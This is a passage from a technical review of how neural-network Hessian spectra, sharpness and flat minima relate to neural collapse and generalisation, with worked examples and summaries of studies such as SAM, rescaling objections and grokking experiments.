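Under cross-entropy the theory predicts that the outliers shrink as the network grows confident. The formula for the largest one, β, is a product of two factors that move in opposite directions. These are the values for ten classes, a four-layer head and 5,000 examples per class, where γ is again the margin by which the correct output exceeds the others:

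| | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.943 | 0.9996 |
| Factor from the weights and features | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Factor from the softmax | 0.0060 | 0.000045 |
| β | 0.014 | 0.0003 |

As the margin doubles, the weights and features become about three times as effective at changing the outputs, but the softmax curvature falls by a factor of 132, so β still falls by a factor of 44.

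The two columns describe the end points of two different runs. In the model, the regularisation strength determines the margin γ, and the strength has to drop from 0.003 to 0.00003 for γ to rise from 5 to 10. The table matches the course of a single run only if the network has already collapsed and its layers stay balanced while its outputs grow.

Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness typically drops, as predicted, near the end of training under cross-entropy, once most examples are classified correctly. To separate the two factors, they also measured the top eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which leaves out the softmax curvature. It kept rising while the top eigenvalues of G and of the full Hessian fell together. This happened both with all ten CIFAR-10 classes and with only aeroplanes and cars. Jastrzębski and colleagues likewise found that after sharpness peaked, it stopped rising with the gradient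 variance. They attribute this to the decay of cross-entropy curvature as the loss goes to zero.

This agreement is stronger evidence for the formula's two factors than for collapse. Any classifier can raise its margins by scaling up its last layer, which lowers its softmax curvature however its features are arranged. The drop is also hard to compare with values of β for one layer of a head, because Cohen and colleagues present it as curves for whole networks.

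Varying the weight decay would be a better test, since the final value of β should be nearly proportional to it. There would be no reason to expect this proportionality if the network only became more confident for a fixed number of steps.

### Sharpness in linear networks

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) calculates the sharpness for a whole linear network, including the layers that the collapse theory replaces with free features. It uses squared loss and studies G. Its exact formulas require whitened inputs, meaning that the data vary by the same amount, ξ, in every direction.

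For two layers, each eigenvalue is ξ times the sum of a squared singular value of the first weight matrix and one of the second. The largest eigenvalue, or sharpness, therefore depends on the sum of the largest squared singular value of each matrix. An earlier analysis gave the larger of these two values instead of their sum, which Singh and colleagues attribute to its leaving out the Hessian blocks that link the layers. In their experiments, the sum became more accurate as training progressed.

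For L layers they assume that the layers are balanced, so that all the weight matrices share the same nonzero singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. The eigenvalues are then

```
ξ × (σᵢ^(2L) − σⱼ^(2L)) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²)        if σᵢ and σⱼ differ
ξ × L σ^(2(L−1))                            if both equal σ
```

Singh and colleagues conclude that the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the square of the smallest layer width, which would be 100 for ten classes. This count leaves out the pairs in which one singular value is zero, but setting σⱼ = 0 in the formula gives a nonzero eigenvalue, ξσᵢ^(2(L−1)). For ten classes of equal size and the 784 pixels of MNIST, a whitened four-layer network would have 100 equal eigenvalues and 7,740 that are a quarter as large. The extra ones come from the first layer, where the inputs have not collapsed. The K² largest eigenvalues still exceed the rest, but only by a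 factor equal to the depth.

If the network fits its labels exactly, the sharpness depends on just three quantities:

```
sharpness  =  L × ξ^(1/L) × (share of the largest class)^(1 − 1/L)
```

With L = 4, ξ = 1 and ten equal classes, this is 0.71. If half the examples belong to one class it is 2.4, and if they all do it is 4. An unbalanced dataset should therefore lead to a sharper solution. With Garrod and Keating's collapsed features as the inputs, the formula gives exactly the eigenvalue in their theorem for the whole head.

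Singh and colleagues then dropped their assumptions one at a time, training on 5,000 images from standard datasets. The sharpness still grew with the share of the largest class when they used an ordinary unbalanced initialisation, and roughly did so with tanh layers. The relationship disappeared when they used raw images instead of whitened ones.

That failure helps explain two disagreements that Singh and colleagues point out between their formula and Cohen and colleagues' results. The formula makes the sharpness independent of dataset size and higher for a dataset dominated by one class, which should be easier to learn. Cohen and colleagues found more sharpening with more data and less on easy tasks, but they trained nonlinear networks on ordinary images and recorded the peak sharpness during training. For Singh and colleagues' four-layer networks trained on whitened data, the predicted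 sharpness is at most 4, while the initial learning rate of 0.01 sets the stability limit at 200, so those networks should finish far below the edge of stability.

The largest eigenvalue can be much larger with raw inputs than with whitened ones. Consider a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, where the first input has variance 100 and is irrelevant to the label, and the second has variance 0.01 and determines it. To produce outputs of size 1, the balanced network needs a weight of √10 from the second input to the hidden unit and a weight of √10 from the hidden unit to the output. G then has eigenvalues of 1,000, 0.2 and 0. With whitened inputs, the largest would be 2. The eigenvalue of 1,000 comes from the weight on the irrelevant input, because any small change in that weight is multiplied by a large signal.

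Images have strong directions of this kind, such as overall brightness. The first eigenvalue to reach 2/η may therefore reflect the inputs more than the classes, and checking this requires examining its eigenvector.

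## Flatness, outliers and generalisation

Much of the interest in the Hessian's largest eigenvalue comes from a conjecture that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1997. They proposed that a network generalises better, meaning that it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data, if training ends at a flat minimum, a large connected region of weights where the error stays roughly constant. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea after finding that large training batches led to sharper minima and worse test results than small ones.

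### Why flat minima might generalise

In one argument, the test loss has the same shape as the training loss, but because the data differ, its minimum lies a distance s away along a direction with curvature λ. The trained weights then have an extra test loss of ½λs². For s = 0.1, this is 0.5 if the curvature is 100 and 0.005 if it is 1.

The other argument is based on the number of bits needed to write the weights down. The loss stays within a fixed tolerance only if the rounding error along a direction with curvature λ is at most proportional to 1/√λ. A direction with 100 times the curvature therefore needs ten times the precision, or about 3.3 extra bits. This means a flat minimum has a shorter description, which suggests less overfitting by Occam's razor.

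The outliers matter most in the shift argument, because the extra loss is proportional to λ. The bulk dominates in the description argument, because the description length depends on the logarithm of every eigenvalue. Making ten outliers 100 times as large adds 33 bits, while dividing a million bulk eigenvalues by four removes a million bits. The description argument is therefore a poor reason to focus on the largest eigenvalue.

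### Rescaling two layers

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised an objection that applies to both arguments. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. One can therefore multiply the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next layer by α, and the network computes exactly the same function. The Hessian, however, changes:

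```
block of the first layer       →  divided by α²
block of the second layer      →  multiplied by α²
blocks linking the two layers  →  unchanged
```

The network with two weights shows the effect. Put a ReLU between the weights, so that the output for input x is b × max(ax, 0), and train it to output 1 for input 1. Every positive pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs give the same output for every input:

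| a | b | Sharpness, a² + b² | Sharpness when steps are proportional to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 10,000 | 2 |

Dinh and colleagues prove that, in such a network, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has arbitrarily sharp equivalents. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails in the opposite way, because the region of nearly constant error around every minimum has infinite volume. In the example, the strip between ab = 0.9 and ab = 1.1 narrows as a grows, but its area is infinite.

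The objection rules out any law that sharp minima must generalise badly, but sharpness and generalisation could still be statistically linked in networks trained in practice. Weight decay favours a = b, and training with very small steps preserves the weights' initial imbalance, so a network is unlikely to end up at a = 100 by accident. Measurements are needed to determine whether the link exists.

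### Measures that survive rescaling

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures sharpness by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. Near a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two corresponding weights. In the example, every entry becomes a²b² = 1, so the last column of the table is 2 in every row.

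Relative flatness, from work by Petzka and colleagues in the same year, combines the curvature of one layer with the size of its weights. Despite the name, it is large when the loss is sharp. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, therefore call it relative sharpness. They use a simplified version that is an upper bound on the original. For the last layer under cross-entropy it is

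```
‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²)
```

where W is the last weight matrix, h the feature vector and p the list of predicted probabilities. Doubling the features and halving W leaves it unchanged.

Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that the simplified version still has a loophole. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all outputs equally, so the probabilities don't change, but ‖W‖² can become arbitrarily large. With two classes and one feature, the rows 1 and −1 give ‖W‖² = 2, while the equivalent rows 10 and 8 give 164. Subtracting the mean row from each row closes the loophole. In ordinarily trained ResNets, the mean row added only 10 to 12 per cent to the measure at first, and weight decay then shrank that share. The loophole matters most when the training objective rewards changes in the measure.

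Confidence is a more serious problem for everyday measurements. The last factor, 1 − ‖p‖², goes to zero as the network becomes certain, so training a little longer makes a minimum look flatter even if the predicted classes stay the same. Adaptive sharpness has the same weakness. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues correct for it in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) by rescaling each example's outputs to a standard spread.

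### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In 2020 Pierre Foret and colleagues turned the conjecture into a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM tries to minimise the largest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, rather than the loss at those weights. It approximates the worst nearby point by taking one step uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Near a minimum, the worst nearby loss exceeds the loss at the minimum by about ½λ₁ρ², where λ₁ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so the method should favour low sharpness. Far from a minimum, the extra loss depends mainly on the length of the gradient.

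SAM improved accuracy on many image tasks. People often cite this as evidence for the conjecture, though SAM could work for reasons other than the one that motivated it. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM, using ten random seeds and the same starting weights and data order for each method. The training accuracies below are the test accuracies plus the reported gap.

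| Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 100% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 4,971 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the flattest networks were the least accurate and that SAM increased relative sharpness. They conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a better function may need a sharper minimum.

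The training accuracies suggest a simpler explanation for the largest differences. Relative sharpness jumps from below 100 to thousands exactly where the networks stop fitting every training image. Those networks are less confident, and under cross-entropy lower confidence means more curvature. The table is therefore good evidence against ranking networks from different training methods by raw relative sharpness, but weaker evidence that sharp solutions are better in themselves.

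A small experiment in the same work, in which networks learned to separate points on two concentric circles, avoids most of this difficulty. As the circles moved closer together, relative sharpness rose, although every network still classified all training and test points correctly. Random labels raised sharpness by orders of magnitude more, and test accuracy fell. High sharpness can therefore accompany memorisation, as the conjecture suggests, but a narrow gap between classes also produces it.

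### Large tests of the correlation

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error across many networks. The correlation is 1 if the sharper network in every pair has the higher error, −1 if it always has the lower error, and 0 if the pairs split evenly. A correlation of 0.30 means that the sharper network has the higher error in 65 per cent of pairs.

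| Networks | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | no useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on altered kinds of images |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on a language task | at most 0.04 |
| up to 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
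| up to 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 without output rescaling |

These networks' errors varied enough for a useful measure to show a pattern, ranging from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent on ImageNet and from 45 to 95 per cent on one test of the BERT models. The CIFAR-10 comparison included only networks with at most 1 per cent training error, so poor convergence cannot explain the result there.

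The ResNets also show how earlier studies could have found a strong link between sharpness and test error. Among networks trained with the same augmentation, sharper ones tended to have higher test error. The link did not hold across groups with different augmentation, because augmentation changed both error and sharpness. Within groups, sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, as expected from the stability limit. A higher learning rate lowered test error in some settings, but in CLIP fine-tuning it damaged useful features, and the correlation changed sign.

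Andriushchenko and colleagues use a simple model to argue that no single sharpness measure could predict generalisation for all data. Each coefficient βᵢ of a linear predictor is a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The two measures can rank predictors in opposite order, since (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (½, ½, ½, ½) has a sum of 2 and a maximum of ½. The sum is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better when all inputs matter equally. Even with the right measure for the data, the correlation between sharpness and generalisation in their experiment was about 0.8.

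Some later work gives more support to flatness as a predictor of generalisation. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact expression for flatness in convolutional networks that average each feature over the image before classifying it, and reports strong evidence that flatness is linked to the generalisation gap. It leaves open how to separate feature geometry from classifier confidence, and the same problem makes the ResNet-18 comparison hard to interpret.

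### The ratio of outliers to bulk

Papyan suggested looking at the gap between outliers and bulk instead of the height of the spectrum. He proved that the ratio of outliers to bulk predicts misclassification, but only for logistic regression on Gaussian classes, where both the ratio and the misclassification rate depend on the signal strength s. With ten classes and a probability of 0.9 for the correct class, raising s from 4 to 16 raises the ratio from 2.9 to 8.6. With the same increase in s, an ideal classifier's chance of scoring an example higher on one particular wrong class than on the correct class falls from 7.9 to 0.23 per cent.

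For deep networks, Papyan has measurements but no theorem about test error. The class means of the features separate from the scatter with depth, and he argues that the ratio of separation to scatter therefore predicts how well a linear classifier could separate the classes at each layer. This is plausible for the data used to compute the ratio, but harder to extend from training data to test data, because a large network can memorise shuffled labels. The unconstrained feature model gives true and shuffled labels the same spectrum, yet a network trained on shuffled labels can only guess on new data. The training ratio therefore cannot predict test error in general. Computing the ratio from test examples would avoid this objection, but with labelled test examples one can measure the error directly.

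Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, come close to testing the idea in deep networks, because their measure also depends on the shape of the spectrum. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum, which gives numbers pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute the Rényi entropy

```
entropy  =  log( p₁^a + p₂^a + … ) / (1 − a)
```

for a chosen order a. The entropy is highest when all eigenvalues are equal. They report a strong and consistent link between an even spectrum and good generalisation, and a training method based on the measure performed far better than a version of SAM based on the largest eigenvalue.

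Clear outliers make a spectrum less even. Take a layer with 4,096 weights, ten outliers at 1 and a bulk at 0.01. For a = 2, the effective number of eigenvalues, which is the exponential of the entropy, is about 248. If the bulk falls to 0.001, the ratio of outliers to bulk rises from 100 to 1,000 and the effective number falls to 20. Papyan's ratio then predicts better generalisation, while Zhang and colleagues' measure predicts worse. Computing both from the same layer-wise spectra across many trained networks would allow a direct comparison. Neither depends on the overall scale of the spectrum, so a network whose eigenvalues are all 1,000 gets the same score as one whose eigenvalues are all 0.001.

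### Rescaling and the ratio

The simplest form of the rescaling objection does not apply to Papyan's ratio. Multiplying a whole layer by α multiplies every eigenvalue of that layer's Hessian by 1/α², so the ratios between eigenvalues stay the same. Zhang and colleagues prove the same invariance for their entropy and note that it holds only layer by layer.

In the full Hessian the ratio can change, because rescaling strengthens one layer's contribution and weakens another's. Consider a two-layer network that fits two examples exactly under squared loss, and suppose its early layer contributes the same curvature in both of two output directions:

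| | Early layer | Late layer | Eigenvalues of the full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 1 and 1 | 100 and 1 | 101 and 2 |
| After rescaling with α = 0.1 | 100 and 100 | 1 and 0.01 | 101 and 100.01 |

The first network has a clear outlier and the second has none, although they compute the same function. A rescaling that raises the curvature of early layers could also hide the outliers of a real network, because class structure is weaker in those layers. The number of outliers in a full Hessian therefore depends on the chosen weights as well as on the function.

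The ratio fails even within one layer if we rescale the units separately, as ReLU networks allow. In the earlier example with two classes and three features, the last layer gave zero weight to the third feature, which varied by ±0.1 within each class. The four class eigenvalues were ½ and the other two were 0.01. Multiplying the third feature's incoming weights by 100 does not change the output, but it raises the two small eigenvalues to 100, so the outliers now come from a feature the network does not use.

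Weighting the Hessian by the sizes of the weights, as adaptive sharpness does, would fix this example, because the third feature's outgoing weights are zero. It would also remove two of the four class eigenvalues, so there would no longer be K² outliers. The directions of the top eigenvectors may be more robust than their eigenvalues. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) rescaled a two-layer ReLU network and found that this changed the spectrum but not the relationship between the top eigenvectors and the boundary between classes.

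### Evidence from delayed generalisation

Flatness and neural collapse both tend to appear late in training, when test accuracy is high, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) separates them using grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often after tens of thousands of further steps, starts to do well on new data.

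A two-layer transformer was trained on modular arithmetic, with half the problems held back for validation. Collapse was measured as the ratio of the scatter within classes to the squared distance between class means. This ratio began to fall while the network was still only memorising. Relative sharpness stayed high until validation accuracy rose, then fell steeply.

Timing alone cannot establish a cause, so they first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss term that rewarded scatter within classes. The features did not collapse, and the angles between class means moved away from those of a simplex frame, but training and validation accuracy were unaffected. This is strong evidence that a network can generalise without collapse. The experiment is also close to the scatter experiment proposed earlier for separating the explanations of the outliers, which would also require counting the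 Hessian's outliers.

In the second intervention, they rewarded relative sharpness instead. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed near 60 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent in the best case. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it stayed near 38 per cent instead of 43 per cent. When they removed the reward partway through the CIFAR-10 run, relative sharpness fell from about 2,210 to 1.9 by the end and accuracy recovered. They conclude that flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation.

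The second intervention is harder to interpret than the first. The formula for relative sharpness implies that training can increase the reward by enlarging the network's weights or making its predictions less certain. Han and colleagues note that the reward conflicts with cross-entropy, which pushes predictions towards certainty. The lower accuracy might therefore come from disrupted training rather than sharpness itself. After removing the reward, they also applied standard regularisation, which helped the recovery.

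By adding a common vector to the rows of the last layer, Opazo produced pairs of networks with identical predictions but a hundredfold difference in simplified relative sharpness. After a single training step with the reward, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. The reward therefore acts on how the weights are stored as well as on the function. Opazo also held the measure at about 100 times its normal value throughout training, using only the part of the weights that does not affect predictions. All five networks started to generalise at the same time as their normal partners, so a low value of the simplified measure is not necessary for generalisation.

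Longer runs on CIFAR-10 reproduced the loss of accuracy, which averaged 10.6 percentage points, and the recovery after removing the reward. They did not consistently reproduce the delay that defines grokking. Three runs memorised the training data without a ten-point gap in test accuracy, and two had the gap but had not memorised the data. Opazo concludes that it remains unresolved whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

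### Flat regions where the network is wrong

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify it. If the loss is flat in the weights, it might also change little when the input changes, because a change in the features has the same effect on the output as a suitable change in the last layer's weights. Walter and colleagues used this correspondence to study whether flatness protects against adversarial examples.

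Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness while an attack altered images step by step. Sharpness rose at first, peaked where the prediction flipped, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. The altered images ended up in very flat regions where the network was confident and wrong, which they call the "uncanny valley".

The factor 1 − ‖p‖² in the formula explains the pattern. For two classes, it is 0.02 at probabilities (0.99, 0.01), rises to 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), and returns to 0.02 at (0.01, 0.99). The correct label does not appear anywhere in the last layer's Hessian under cross-entropy, so low curvature at an input shows that the network is certain, whether or not it is right.

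In another experiment, the last layer's weights were multiplied by factors from 0.25 to 50. With larger factors, the loss was flatter and stayed almost constant under small changes to the image, then rose sharply as the changes grew. The scaling doesn't change which class has the highest output, so it cannot prevent any misclassifications.

Walter and colleagues also derive a bound on how much the loss can rise when the input changes, but Opazo found an error in the step from one example to a dataset. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the training set is zero, but the gradients of individual examples usually are not. For example, if two of three identical inputs have one label and the third has another, the best classifier gives the majority label a probability of ⅔. Changing the input by 1 per cent then raises the loss on a majority example by 0.0023, more than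 210 times the bound. The error affects the robustness guarantee but not the formula or the attack experiments.

### Controlling flatness through collapse

Garrod and Keating cite both lines of work when they suggest that one could control flatness by shaping deep neural collapse. This would be convenient if the last layer's Hessian is enough to measure the effect of flatness on generalisation, and if collapse determines that Hessian.

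Han and colleagues support part of this argument with a theorem that collapse leads to low relative sharpness in the last layer. With ten classes and class means at distance 1 from their centre, the bound falls from 1.5 to 0.00009 when the scale of the last layer's weights doubles from 10 to 20. This drop comes entirely from the larger weights and would happen with any linearly separable features. In the direct test, preventing collapse left relative sharpness unchanged.

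Garrod and Keating's results for cross-entropy also limit what shaping collapse could achieve. The arrangement of the class means determines the number of outliers and the directions of their eigenvectors, but the size of the largest outlier is nearly proportional to the weight decay. Two networks with the same collapsed arrangement can therefore differ greatly in sharpness. The curvature of the last layer also does not determine that of the other layers, since rescaling the weights can raise one and lower the other. The theorem that extends the outlier results to the full Hessian requires a head far deeper than those used in practice.

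The larger gap is between training and test data. Collapse describes where the features of training examples lie, and Han and colleagues point out that a network can collapse its training set perfectly and still map test examples to the wrong class means. They argue that flatness helps only if the training features are representative of new data. Controlling collapse would at best control curvature on the training set. Test error would still depend on how close the features of new examples are to their own class mean.
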